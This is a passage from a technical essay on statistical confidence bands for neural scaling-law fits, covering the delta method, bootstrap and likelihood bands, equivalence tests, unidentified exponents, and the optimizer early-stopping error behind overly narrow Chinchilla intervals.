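- ∂L/∂E = 1
- ∂L/∂A = C^(−a)
- ∂L/∂a = −A·C^(−a)·ln C

Let g be the column of these three derivatives, evaluated at the fitted coefficients, and let Ω be the estimated covariance matrix of the coefficients. The delta method gives the standard error as s(C) = √(gᵀΩg). Written out, this is

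s² = Var(E) + C^(−2a)·Var(A) + (A·C^(−a)·ln C)²·Var(a) + 2C^(−a)·Cov(E, A) − 2A·C^(−a)·ln C·Cov(E, a) − 2A·C^(−2a)·ln C·Cov(A, a)

The covariances can't be left out, because the errors in E and a are strongly correlated. A higher floor needs a steeper fall above it to fit the same runs. If the noise is constant in ln L, as in the nine-run example, the laboratory would fit ln L and divide each derivative by L. Measuring C in units of, say, 10^20 FLOP keeps ln C small and makes the estimates of A and a less correlated, which makes the computation more stable without changing the band.

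Once the laboratory has s(C), it finds c by the simulation in the plug-in algorithm. With three coefficients, c can't exceed the projection value √χ²(3), which is 2.80, so the simultaneous band is at most 43 percent wider than the pointwise one.

As C increases, the second and third derivatives shrink to zero, and s(C) approaches the standard error of E. So a band around a floor law levels off at a constant width in loss, while a band around a pure power law keeps widening on log-log axes. The constant width can still be very large, because a ladder that bends little contains little information about the floor. Zhao and Ren also note that estimating the floor adds uncertainty, which is tied to the errors in the other two coefficients.

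Suppose the losses measured in the nine runs lie exactly on the pure power law. The best-fitting floor is then zero, but its standard error is 34 percent of the loss at 10^20. At 10^24, the standard error of the fitted ln L is 0.039, compared with 0.011 for the straight line. With the ceiling value of 2.80, the half-width there is 0.11 in ln L, so the band runs from 10 percent below the fitted curve to 12 percent above it. With the same data and noise, the band is about four times as wide as before because the laboratory no longer assumes that the floor is zero.

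### Where the linear approximation fails

The delta method treats the curve as linear in its coefficients over the range of their likely errors, and that range is wide for the floor, E, in the nine-run example. A higher floor makes the fitted curve bend more. The linear approximation makes the bend proportional to E, but if the curve must keep the same slope in the middle of the ladder, the bend is actually proportional to E/(L − E), where L is the loss there. When the floor is half of that loss, the actual bend is twice the approximate one.

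The approximation also treats floors below zero as no less plausible than floors above it. Loss can't be negative, so the curve can't level off below zero, yet half of the delta-method band depends on negative floors.

Cheng (2005), in *Bootstrapping Simultaneous Confidence Bands*, describes two ways to do without the linear approximation. Both begin with an ellipsoid of plausible coefficients around the best fit, whose size comes from the chi-squared distribution. For a floor law, the first method would go as follows:

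1. Draw three standard normal numbers and rescale them so that their squares add up to 7.81, the 95 percent quantile for three degrees of freedom.
2. Multiply them by a triangular "square root" of Ω and add the result to the fitted coefficients. This gives a random point on the surface of the ellipsoid.
3. Calculate the loss curve for that point, without approximating it.
4. Repeat many times, and take the highest and lowest curve at each compute level as the limits of the band.

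The ellipsoid still assumes that the coefficients have normal errors. Cheng's second method relaxes this assumption by repeatedly simulating new data from the fitted curve and refitting the curve. It then uses Ω to measure each refit's squared distance from the original fit, and replaces 7.81 with the 95 percent quantile of these squared distances.

Cheng tried the methods on 32 tuberculosis notification rates from Morocco, grouped by age and year, using a curve with five coefficients. The 90 percent band from the linear approximation included negative notification rates, which are impossible. The bootstrap band was somewhat wider and did not go below zero. The bootstrap band is more sensible in this example, but its coverage is unknown because Cheng did not measure how often either band would contain a known true curve.

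A likelihood-based band also drops the ellipsoid. It keeps every set of coefficients that fits the runs almost as well as the best one, and it can exclude negative floors. With normal errors and known noise variance, "almost as well" means that the sum of squared residuals exceeds the smallest possible sum by no more than 7.81 times that variance. For the nine runs, the band at 10^24 extends from about 3 percent below the fitted curve to 10 percent above it. The lower limit comes from a pure power law with a slightly steeper slope, and the upper limit from a curve whose floor is about half the loss at 10^20. A quantile-based bootstrap band would be lopsided for the same reason if the refits excluded negative floors.

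In many ordinary problems, the choice of method makes little difference. *Confidence Bands*, a guide to software for nonlinear fitting, compares methods on the heights of loblolly pines, which level off with age much as a loss curve does. The delta method, the bootstrap and random draws of the coefficients gave nearly the same band, even though the estimates of the final height and the growth rate had a correlation of −0.99. However, the trees' ages covered the range of interest. Different coefficients that fit the same data must give similar curves within that range, but the curves can separate quickly outside it.

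The same guide suggests comparing the covariance matrix from the fitting formula with the one from bootstrap refits, since a large difference indicates a problem. This check would take little computation for a scaling ladder. Neither the formula nor the ellipsoid is reliable if several solutions fit the data almost equally well, which Mlodozeniec and Frei found to be common for scaling laws.

### Reading the band sideways

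A laboratory often wants to know the reverse, how much compute it would need to reach a certain loss. The equivalent in dose-response studies is the effective dose, which produces a response with a stated probability. To get a confidence set for it, researchers draw a horizontal line at the target response and keep every dose at which the line is inside the band. If the band contains the true curve, the curve must cross the target at one of those doses. This holds for every target at once, so researchers can choose the target after seeing the data.

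*Confidence sets for a level set in linear regression* (Wan, Liu and Bretz, 2022) proves a version of this for the whole region where a regression curve is above or below a threshold. One example uses 35 observations of birth weight and infant mortality among Black infants in California to find the birth weights at which the mortality rate is at least 1 percent. With 95 percent confidence, the rate is at least 1 percent for all weights from 0.85 kg, the lowest in the data, to 2.42 kg, and below 1 percent for weights above 2.84 kg. Between 2.42 and 2.84 kg, the band contains the threshold, so the rate could be on either side of it.

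For the nine runs, the target is the fitted loss at 10^24 FLOP. The band contains this loss at every compute level from 6.1 × 10^23 to 1.74 × 10^24 FLOP, so the laboratory might need anywhere from 39 percent less to 74 percent more compute than the fitted line suggests. The range extends further above 10^24 than below it because the band is wider at larger compute.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Under a pure power law with exponent a, a change of w in ln L is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(w/a). When a is 0.05, w/a is 20w, so a small error in loss becomes a large error in compute. At 10^24, 2.6 percent in loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in compute.

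| Compute | Half-width, pointwise | Half-width, sup-t | Equivalent factor in compute (sup-t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.3 |
| 10^24 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.7 |
| 10^26 | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.2 |

For a single target fixed in advance, the pointwise value of 1.96 is enough, and the factor at 10^24 falls to about 1.5. *Simultaneous Confidence Sets For Several Effective Doses* (Tompsett, Biedermann and Liu, 2018) gives values of c for several targets on a curve with two coefficients. At the 95 percent level, c is 2.24 for two targets, 2.34 for three and 2.39 for four, compared with 2.45 for any number, so the saving is already small at four.

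Their medical example shows that the answer can lack an upper limit. Using data from 341 heart patients, Tompsett and colleagues treated the level of triglyceride, a fat in the blood, as the "dose". They estimated the levels at which a non-smoker's chance of another heart attack within four years reaches 40, 50 and 60 percent. With the critical value for two targets, the lower limits were 365, 442 and 518, but none had an upper limit. They attribute this to the shape of the logistic curve. A more direct reason is that the estimated effect of triglyceride was only 1.2 standard errors from zero, so the band could include a curve that never rises to the target. In the nine-run example, the slope is 45 standard errors from zero, and the straight-line fit always gives a finite answer.

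The problem returns when the scaling law includes a loss floor E. Zhao and Ren invert this law to get the compute needed for a target loss L, C = (A/(L − E))^(1/a), which grows without limit as L approaches E. If the band at large compute includes floors above the target, the upper limit on compute is infinite.

A small difference in loss also corresponds to a much larger difference in compute when the curve is near its floor. In Besiroglu's refit of the Chinchilla law, the fitted loss at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP is about 1.97, which is 0.16 above the floor of 1.817. A loss 2.6 percent higher corresponds to about one-fifth of that compute, and a loss 2.6 percent lower corresponds to about nine times that compute.

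Another option is to bootstrap the required compute directly. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes this for trials that look for the shortest adequate length of treatment. The researchers refit the duration-response curve to each bootstrap sample, record the shortest adequate duration on each curve and build a confidence interval from those durations. They then choose the shortest duration in the trial that lies above the interval's upper limit. A laboratory could do the same with a scaling law and a single target loss. It should count any refitted curve whose floor is above the target as requiring infinite compute, because dropping such curves would understate the compute needed.

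## Can the band separate the trend from a flat line or another trend?

A sup-t band tests every fully specified curve at once, because it excludes any curve that is more than c standard errors from the fit at even one point. A laboratory that already knows which claim it wants to check can usually do better with a test built for that claim. The nine hypothetical runs, with a fitted exponent of 0.05 and known noise of 1 percent, illustrate the size of the improvement.

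### A flat trend over the runs

The loss is flat over the ladder if the line's slope is zero, whatever its height. A horizontal line is most likely to stay inside the band if it crosses the fitted line at 10^20 FLOP, the middle of the ladder. Its distance from the fit is then the size of the fitted slope times |x − 20|. The half-width of the whole-line band is always more than 2.45 standard errors of the slope times |x − 20|, but approaches that value at very large and very small compute. So some horizontal line fits inside the whole-line band exactly when the fitted slope is within 2.45 standard errors of zero.

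A direct test of the slope can rule out a flat line once the slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The band is less sensitive because it also allows for error in the line's height, which doesn't affect whether the line is flat. A band limited to the range of the runs has a slightly smaller critical value, 2.41, but is an even weaker test of flatness because a horizontal line only has to stay inside it between 10^18 and 10^22. A horizontal line can do this unless the slope is more than 2.87 standard errors from zero.

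The table converts these limits into exponents. The limits apply to an exponent of zero and to any other exponent the laboratory fixes in advance.

| Method | Standard errors needed | Difference in exponent needed | True difference found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test of the slope | 1.96 | 0.0022 | 0.0031 |
| Whole-line band | 2.45 | 0.0027 | 0.0037 |
| Band from 10^18 to 10^22 | 2.87 | 0.0032 | 0.0042 |

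The choice of method doesn't matter for the nine runs, because their slope is 45 standard errors from zero. The direct test would miss a slope of that size only if the noise were about 23 percent instead of 1 percent. Even if all nine runs were within a factor of two in compute, the slope would be 3.4 standard errors from zero.

These tests look for a straight-line trend, so they can miss a loss that falls and then rises again, whose overall slope could be zero. Analysis of variance can detect such a curve because it compares averages without assuming a shape. Gutjahr and Bornkamp (2015) suggest in *Likelihood Ratio Tests for a Dose-Response Effect using Multiple Nonlinear Regression Models* that worries about choosing the wrong curve may be why analysis of variance has dominated mid-stage drug trials, despite being less efficient. It also needs either repeated runs at each compute level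 or a separate estimate of the noise.

### A plateau beyond the runs

The extended band stays within 2.6 percent of the fit up to 10^24 FLOP. The fitted loss falls by 21 percent between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so no horizontal line across that range fits inside the band. The laboratory appears to have ruled out a plateau.

But a curve that follows the fitted line up to 10^22 and is flat from there on fits the runs equally well, because it matches the line at all nine compute levels. The band excludes this curve only because the laboratory assumed a straight line. A law with a loss floor also excludes it, because such a law can flatten only gradually. At 10^24, the top of the likelihood-based band for the floor law is 10 percent above the fitted line but still about 13 percent below the loss at 10^22.

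Only runs above 10^22 can test for the plateau. If it is real, a run at 10^24 should land 0.23 above the line in ln L, nearly 16 times the standard error for predicting a single run there, and a run at 10^22.5 should land 4.7 standard errors above the line. Even the smaller run would use about twice as much compute as the whole ladder, and it could miss a gradual bend beyond the data, which is harder to detect than an abrupt plateau.

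If the straight line continues, the nine runs imply with one-sided 95 percent confidence that the next tenfold increase in compute will lower the loss by at least 10.5 percent. Under a pure power law, the same figure applies to a tenfold increase starting from 10^30 FLOP, so the claim depends mostly on the assumed formula.

The laboratory should calculate this figure from the slope rather than from the edges of the band. Subtracting the upper limit at 10^23 from the lower limit at 10^22 would give a guaranteed fall of only 7.7 percent. This assumes the fit could be too high at 10^22 and too low at 10^23, each by as much as the band allows. But the errors at the two levels have a correlation of 0.99, so they largely cancel in the difference.

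### A different exponent or a different curve

If another laboratory has published a line with both a height and an exponent, the whole-line band is the right tool for comparison. It excludes the published line exactly when the standard joint test of the two coefficients rejects it. If only the exponent is in question, the direct test of the exponent is better, and it can distinguish the fitted value of 0.05 from any exponent more than 0.0022 away.

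That precision depends on assuming no loss floor. Suppose the nine losses lie exactly on the fitted line. A power law with an exponent of 0.08 plus a floor of three-eighths of the loss at 10^20 has the same slope in the middle of the runs' range and bends only slightly. It raises the sum of squared residuals by about 3 times the noise variance, less than the 3.84 times that a 95 percent likelihood interval for one coefficient allows. If we fit the floor too, the nine runs aren't enough to distinguish an exponent of 0.05 from one of 0.08.

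Comparing two fitted curves is harder because both have errors. A common shortcut is to draw a band around each and call the curves different only if the bands don't overlap. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to misinterpretations, shows why overlap is a poor criterion. Its example has two 95 percent intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although a test of the difference gives P = 0.03. The shortcut adds the two standard errors together, but the standard error of a difference between independent estimates is always smaller than their sum. (If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, so the mistake is only in one direction.)

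Suppose the laboratory trains a second ladder with a different recipe, using nine runs at the same compute levels and with the same noise. The two fitted lines meet at 10^20, but the second has an exponent of 0.055. The two sup-t bands separate only where the curves differ by more than √2 × 2.43, or 3.4, standard errors of the difference. The curves never differ by that much between 10^18 and 10^24, so the bands overlap throughout that range. Yet the exponents differ by 3.2 standard errors, which gives a P value of about 0.002.

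The remedy is to build one sup-t band for the difference between the curves:

f̂2(x) − f̂1(x) ± c·√(s1(x)² + s2(x)²)

This formula assumes the two ladders have independent errors. The critical value comes from the same simulation as for a single curve, except that each draw contains random errors in the coefficients of both fits. The difference between two straight lines is also a straight line, and here it has the same pattern of errors as a single ladder, so c is again 2.43 for the range up to 10^24. For two floor laws, the floors affect the difference only through E2 − E1, which leaves five uncertain quantities, so c can't exceed 3.33.

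In the example, the difference band excludes zero above about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, where the second recipe has the lower loss, and below about 2.7 × 10^18, where it has the higher loss. At 10^24, the second recipe's loss is 4.5 percent lower, with a band from 0.9 to 8.0 percent. The band shows where each recipe is better, which a test of the exponents alone can't do. If the laboratory cared only about 10^24 from the start, it could use a critical value of 1.96 instead of 2.43, and the range would be 1.6 to 7.3 percent.

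### A new run off the trend

To judge a single new run, the laboratory needs a prediction interval. With the nine runs, the typical prediction error at 10^24 is √(0.0109² + 0.01²), or 0.0148, so a new run must differ from the fitted line by about 2.9 percent to count as a departure. If the laboratory had to estimate the noise from the nine runs and again got 1 percent, the threshold would be 3.5 percent.

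A band for the curve would give far too many false alarms if used to judge new runs. According to the guide to misinterpretations, a 95 percent confidence interval from one study has only an 83 percent chance of containing the estimate from a second study of the same size. A new run at 10^24 has an 85 percent chance of landing inside the pointwise band and a 93 percent chance of landing inside the sup-t band. At 10^20, where the curve is known best, the pointwise band would contain only 46 percent of ordinary runs.

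A laboratory that checks several runs can apply a Bonferroni correction. With five new runs, each gets a 99 percent interval, and the threshold at 10^24 rises to 3.8 percent. Averaging repeated runs at 10^24 lowers the threshold, but never below 2.1 percent, because averaging does not reduce the uncertainty in the line they are compared with.

A normal run with 44 percent less compute would reach a loss 2.9 percent above the line. A fault that wasted a third of the compute would therefore usually go unnoticed at this scale. A run outside the interval is evidence that something differs from the ladder, but the cause could be a fault, better or worse settings, or a bend in the true curve.

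### Showing that a trend is flat

If a horizontal line fits inside the band, the laboratory cannot rule out a flat trend, but this does not show that the trend is flat, because a noisy ladder can give the same result when the loss is falling. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly present a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter, though no ordinary test can show that it is exactly zero.

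An equivalence test starts with a margin below which an effect counts as negligible. It reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the margin unless the data reject this. In Halsey's hypothetical example, a biologist decides in advance that a difference of less than 10 heartbeats per minute between walking and rutting deer is not meaningful. The biologist then tests whether the difference is below +10 and whether it is above −10, and can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. With each test at the 5 percent level, this is the same as checking that a 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10.

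Suppose the laboratory had scored the nine runs on a kind of text that models hardly learn, and the fitted exponent was 0.001. Before training, it had set a margin of 0.005, at which ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 1 percent. With 1 percent noise, the 90 percent interval for the exponent is −0.0008 to 0.0028, which is within the margin, so the trend is flat for practical purposes. With 10 percent noise, the interval is −0.017 to 0.019, which includes a trend in which ten times the compute lowers the loss by more than 4 percent. Neither exponent differs significantly from zero, but only the less noisy result supports a claim of flatness.

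*Replication of null results* calls the choice of margin the main challenge. For a scaling law, the laboratory could base the margin on cost, for instance by using the smallest fall in loss that would justify ten times the compute. It has to fix the margin before seeing the fit, because almost any result counts as equivalent to zero if the margin is wide enough. The test applies only within the range of the runs.

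The same approach can show that two whole curves are practically the same. Bretz, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the similarity of dose response and target doses*, apply it to a weight-loss drug taken once or twice a day. Their trial was unfinished, so they simulated data for 350 patients in seven equal groups. They fitted an Emax curve to each schedule and calculated upper and lower confidence limits for the difference between the curves at every dose. The curves count as similar if the highest upper limit is below the margin δ and the lowest lower limit is above −δ. The limits reached 2.10 and −2.75 percentage points of weight loss, so the curves would count as similar only if the margin were above 2.75. That is more than two-fifths of the largest possible effect in either fitted curve.

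The limits in this test are pointwise and one-sided, with no sup-t critical value. This is valid because if the true curves differ by δ or more, they do so at some dose, and the test can falsely claim similarity only if the confidence limit at that dose misses the true difference. The chance of that is at most 5 percent for a one-sided 95 percent limit. By contrast, to show that two curves differ somewhere, researchers search all doses for a gap, which raises the chance of a false positive.

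So for two scaling ladders like the nine-run one, the multiplier is 1.645 instead of 2.43. Even if both ladders gave the same fitted line, the laboratory could claim equivalence only within 1.4 percent of the loss over the range of the runs, or within 2.5 percent up to 10^24 if both straight lines continue. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that two truly equal exponents are equivalent, it would need a margin of about 0.0046, almost a tenth of the exponent.

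Even with pointwise limits, the test can be very cautious. Bretz and colleagues simulated curves whose true difference was exactly at the margin, where the test should falsely claim similarity 5 percent of the time. With 30 observations per curve and the smallest margin, the rate was between 0 and 1.2 percent, depending on the noise. With 150 observations, it rose to between 3.1 and 5.0 percent. In a comparison of Emax curves, it was zero for the smallest margin but reached 6.8 percent for the largest. A test this cautious in small samples will also miss many curves that really are similar.

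Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Equivalence of regression curves*, found the same weakness in an earlier test based on a confidence band for the difference, and proposed a bootstrap that avoids the band:

1. Fit both curves and record the distance between them, such as their largest gap over the range.
2. If the distance is below the margin, refit the curves under the constraint that it equals the margin.
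3. Simulate many new data sets from these constrained curves, refit each one freely and record its distance.
4. Claim equivalence if the original distance is smaller than 95 percent of the simulated ones.

The simulated data come from curves that differ just enough to matter, which is the hardest case to distinguish from equivalence. Dette and colleagues showed that this test had more power than the band-based test. For scaling laws, the largest gap is probably a better measure of the distance between curves than the average gap over the range, since a laboratory usually cares most about the largest compute levels.

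### When the exponent has no meaning

Testing for flatness is straightforward with a pure power law, which is a straight line on log-log axes. It is harder with the floor law, L = E + A·C^(−a). If A is zero, the loss is E at every compute level and the exponent a has no effect on it, so no number of runs could estimate a. Statisticians call such a parameter unidentified.

The loss also becomes flat if a is zero, because C^(−a) is then 1 and the loss is E + A everywhere. The runs can reveal the sum of E and A but not how it divides between them. When a is small but not zero, the curve is close to

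L ≈ (E + A) − A·a·ln C

so the runs determine the height E + A and the slope A·a. Only the slight bend in the curve gives any information about the three coefficients separately.

The delta method fails in both cases. When A is zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to a is zero at every compute level, and when a is zero, the derivatives with respect to E and A are identical. Either way, the formula for the coefficients' covariance matrix requires dividing by zero. The normal approximation behind the sup-t band therefore fails when the true trend is flat, which is the case a test of flatness has to consider.

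Robert Davies analysed this kind of problem in papers of 1977 and 1987. King and Shively (1991), in *Locally Optimal Testing when a Nuisance Parameter is Present*, explain that standard tests are difficult to apply when a coefficient exists only under the alternative hypothesis, and that Davies showed how to put an upper bound on the false-alarm rate. To test the floor law, the researcher fixes the exponent a, which makes the law linear in E and A, and uses ordinary regression to get a t-statistic for A. The researcher repeats this for every value of a and takes the largest absolute t-statistic. This maximum tends to be larger than a single t-statistic even when the true loss is flat, because the search picks the exponent that best fits the noise.

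Hotelling's tube method calculates the critical value from the range of curve shapes that the exponent allows. Over the nine runs, a very small exponent gives nearly a straight line, and a very large one gives a drop after the smallest run followed by a plateau. If each shape is represented as a point on a sphere, varying the exponent between these extremes traces a path about 1.15 radians long. With this length, the tube formula gives a critical value of about 2.28 when the noise is known. A laboratory that used 1.96 would declare a flat trend to be sloping about 10 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. If it counted A and a as two ordinary coefficients and used the chi-squared value of 2.45, the rate would be about 3 percent.

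The chi-squared critical value is conservative here, but this isn't guaranteed. Gutjahr and Bornkamp point out that it depends only on the number of coefficients, not on how much of the sphere the curve covers. They construct a model with one slope and one shape coefficient whose curve passes close to every point on the sphere. For any chi-squared critical value, some model of this kind makes the test always find an effect, even in pure noise.

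Simulation avoids both the formula and the normal approximation. Hansen (1996), in *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified under the Null Hypothesis*, showed that simulation can approximate the distribution of such test statistics when the null hypothesis is true. For a scaling ladder it would go as follows:

1. Choose a fine grid of exponents. At each one, regress the measured losses on C^(−a), and record the largest absolute t-statistic for A.
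2. Simulate a flat ladder by drawing one random normal error for each run. The height of the flat line makes no difference.
3. Repeat the search over the grid on the simulated losses and record the largest t-statistic again.
4. Do this thousands of times. The P value is the share of simulated ladders whose largest t-statistic is at least as large as the real one.

Gutjahr and Bornkamp warn that refitting a nonlinear model to flat data is numerically unstable, because the likelihood hardly changes with the shape coefficient and may have several local peaks. The grid avoids this problem because the regression at each fixed exponent has an exact solution. The same simulation also works when the noise level is unknown, as long as the t-statistics use the estimated noise in both the real and the simulated data. For nine runs the critical value is then about 3.0, compared with 2.36 for an exponent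 fixed in advance. Davies (2002), *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extends the earlier theory to an unknown noise level.

The same difficulty arises when the laboratory suspects that the exponent changed somewhere within the ladder but doesn't know where. If there was no change, the location of the break has no meaning. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, give a change at an unknown point as an example of this non-standard problem. For a kink in the nine-run line, the tube formula gives a critical value of about 2.5 when the laboratory tries every possible location. Using 1.96 instead could produce a false alarm up to 18 percent of the time.

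Even with the correct value, the test is poor at detecting breaks near the top of the ladder, which matter most because any extrapolation begins there. A kink at 10^20 would need to change the exponent by about 0.011 to be significant. A kink at 10^21.5 has only one run beyond it and would need to change the exponent by about 0.028, more than half of its original value. The test could therefore miss a considerable weakening of the trend near the top.

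The normal approximation also fails when the trend is nearly, but not exactly, flat. Xu Cheng (2014), in *Uniform Inference in Nonlinear Models with Mixed Identification Strength*, simulated standard t-tests with 500 observations and two nonlinear terms. The tests were accurate for some true coefficients and poor for others. The range of coefficients where they fail shrinks as the number of observations grows, but only at the same rate as the standard errors, so the tests can be unreliable for a coefficient a few standard errors from zero, however large the sample.

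The two-input law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, has this structure, because α drops out if A is zero and β drops out if B is zero. A laboratory would check whether more training data lowers the loss by testing whether B is zero. The correct critical value for this test depends on how well the runs determine α, which depends on the size of A. Xu Cheng derives a test that stays accurate however strong or weak each term is. Andrews and Cheng provide robust confidence sets for a class of models that includes laws with a single such term, in *Estimation and Inference with Weak, Semi-strong, and Strong Identification*.

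## Does the usual fitting procedure give a trustworthy curve and standard error?

A sup-t band takes its center from the fitted curve and its width from the estimated covariance matrix Ω. For the straight line through the nine hypothetical runs, exact formulas give both. A law with a loss floor has no such formulas, so a computer has to search for the best coefficients, and it can stop at ones that don't fit best. A larger critical value c does not fix this, because it only multiplies the standard error that the search produces.

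### The standard recipe

Researchers who fit the floor law directly mostly follow a recipe from Hoffmann and colleagues. For each run, it takes the residual z, which is the logarithm of the fitted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss. It then applies the Huber loss with a threshold δ of 0.001:

Huber(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ·(|z| − δ/2) otherwise

The fitting error is the total over all runs, and the best coefficients are those that make it smallest. An algorithm called L-BFGS searches for them. It starts from a guess and adjusts the coefficients in steps to reduce the error, using the slopes at its last few steps to estimate how the error curves. It stops when further progress looks negligible. Because the error can have several local minima, the team ran the search from each of 4,500 guesses in a grid and kept the best result.

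With squared errors, a run ten times farther from the curve has ten times the influence on it. The Huber loss stops this growth once a run's residual passes a threshold δ. Hoffmann's team found that a higher δ made the law fit the smallest runs too closely and predict larger ones poorly.

But a threshold of 0.001 is so low that, with 1 percent noise as in the nine-run example, about 92 percent of residuals exceed it, and the recipe nearly minimizes the sum of absolute residuals. If the noise is normal, the standard errors are then about 22 percent larger than with least squares, at least in large samples. Fitting with the Huber loss but taking Ω from the least-squares formula would therefore make the band about 18 percent too narrow.

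The Huber loss also gives little protection against runs with unusual inputs. The 245 runs that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed included five with very few training tokens per parameter and losses up to 70 percent above those of runs with similar compute. The team left these five out of its main fit. Including them raised B from 2,085 to 12,530 and its standard error from 1,293 to 61,650.

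The choice of fitting error affects the estimates even without such extreme runs. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, fitted the floor law to 217 of the Chinchilla runs. Changing from squared errors to the Huber loss moved β from 0.459 to 0.408 and the floor from 1.905 to 1.827. A bootstrap that uses one fitting error throughout doesn't account for this difference.

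### An interval about fifty times too narrow

The best-known failure of the recipe concerns how to divide compute between model size and data. Under the floor law, the allocation exponent, β/(α+β), determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the law to 100 samples, each containing 80 percent of the data, and reported a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent. Their two other methods, which did not fit the whole law, gave ranges of 0.488 to 0.502 and 0.462 to 0.534, which are 14 and 72 times as wide.

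Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018 from their 240 reconstructed runs. An 80 percent interval would then be 2 × 1.28 × 0.018, or about 0.046, wide, which is 46 times the width Hoffmann's team reported. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the reported one would need 46² × 240, or about 510,000, runs. Hoffmann's team had trained between 400 and 500 models.

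The sampling scheme can explain only a small part of the discrepancy. If each 80 percent sample were drawn without replacement, the samples would overlap so much that their estimates would vary by only about half a standard error. Even then, the interval would be more than 20 times as wide as the reported one.

One of the original authors later explained that the optimizer had stopped too early. The team had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. A run that misses the curve by 1 percent contributes less than 0.00001, so the average was tiny, while the sum over 400 such runs would be about 0.004. Optimizers commonly stop when the fitting error or its slope changes by less than a fixed amount, which can happen long before the minimum when the numbers are this small. In the bootstrap, the coefficients barely moved from where each refit began, so the refits nearly agreed.

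Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, checked the correction with data from another figure in the Chinchilla paper. Besiroglu's team had read losses from the colors of plotted points, which limited precision to about 0.01. Sun and Xiao decoded the stored positions of 115 points, which were generally accurate to three or four significant figures. Their bootstrap interval for the allocation exponent was still about 0.045 wide, so the corrected interval's width cannot be due to imprecise reading of the figure.

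They could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the converged fit to the full data. This common shortcut should be harmless if each refit runs until it reaches its own minimum. The result fits well with the original author's explanation, since an optimizer that stops early leaves each refit close to its starting point, and refits that share a starting point then look almost identical whatever the data.

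Early stopping also affected the fitted curve. Even with unrounded coefficients, the original fit is worse than the refit by 42 units of log-likelihood, a large difference for 240 runs. For a model with Chinchilla's size and training data, the original coefficients predict a loss of 1.92 and the refitted ones 1.97. Because both losses are close to the floor, that gap is equivalent to roughly a tenfold difference in compute. The original fit also implies that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refit implies about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used.

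Rounding caused a separate error. The paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which raises the law's data term by about 13 percent for a model trained on 10^11 tokens.

A sup-t band built from such refits would be nearly useless. If the standard error of the fitted loss were too small by the same factor of 46, a band with a critical value of 2.8 would extend only 0.06 true standard errors on each side of the fitted curve. It would contain the true loss at any given compute level about 5 percent of the time.

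### Why the search stops early

The shape of the fitting error explains why the floor law is so prone to this problem. Using noise-free data from a law with α = 0.465 and β = 0.155, Czech and colleagues found that the fitting error near the minimum curved about 3.5 × 10^11 times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its flattest. The steep directions mainly involved the exponents, and the flat ones mainly involved the coefficients A and B. An optimizer can therefore converge on the exponents but stop before it has converged on A and B, because the fitting error has almost stopped falling.

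Their remedy, variable projection, uses the same shortcut as the grid search in the flatness test. Regression finds E, A and B exactly for any fixed α and β, so the computer searches over only two numbers. In the same example, the ratio between the strongest and weakest curvature fell to about 11.

Five fitting methods were each tested on 9,216 noisy synthetic data sets. When the search over all five coefficients began from a single random guess, the largest error in the allocation exponent was 296 percent. The standard recipe reduced the largest error to 44 percent, and variable projection reduced it to 34 percent. A laboratory normally fits its ladder only once, so rare large errors matter as much as the typical error.

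Variable projection requires squared errors in the loss itself and doesn't work directly with the Huber loss on logarithms. When residuals are small, however, weighting each run's squared error by one over the square of its measured loss approximates squared errors in ln L while keeping the law linear in E, A and B.

### Fits that nearly tie

Even a perfect search returns only one set of coefficients, and very different sets may fit almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this the Rashomon effect, a term from statistics.

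Their envelope comes from branch and bound, a method that rules out whole regions of coefficients at once. For a law in compute alone, it goes as follows:

1. Rewrite the law in terms of the floor E, the height of the falling term at the smallest run, and e^(−a). Increasing any of these raises the predicted loss, or leaves it unchanged, at every run in the ladder.
2. Take a box of possible values. Its lowest corner gives the lowest prediction for each run, and its highest corner gives the highest.
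3. Find the error that no fit in the box can avoid. For example, if the predictions for a run lie between 2.5 and 2.6 and its measured loss is 2.7, every fit in the box misses by at least 3.8 percent. These unavoidable errors give a lower bound on the fitting error.
4. Discard the box if its lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise, split it in two and repeat.

The search ends when no remaining box could improve on the best fit found so far by more than a chosen tolerance. This proves that the fit is within that tolerance of the best possible over the range of coefficients searched. L-BFGS gives no such proof, however many starting points it uses.

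To find the highest plausible loss at some larger compute level, the computer searches the boxes with the highest predictions first. It discards any box that can't contain a near-optimal fit, and stops when the remaining box with the highest prediction contains only near-optimal fits. A similar search finds the lowest plausible loss. Repeating both searches at many compute levels gives the envelope.

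On the synthetic ladder with the 74.6-fold disagreement about compute, predicted losses at 300 times the largest training compute ranged from 0.120 to 0.239 among all fits within 1 percent of the lowest fitting error. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated the ladder's ten runs with 2 percent noise from a curve whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33, and deliberately chose a curve that several floor laws would fit well. The example therefore shows that near-ties can be this serious, but not how often they are.

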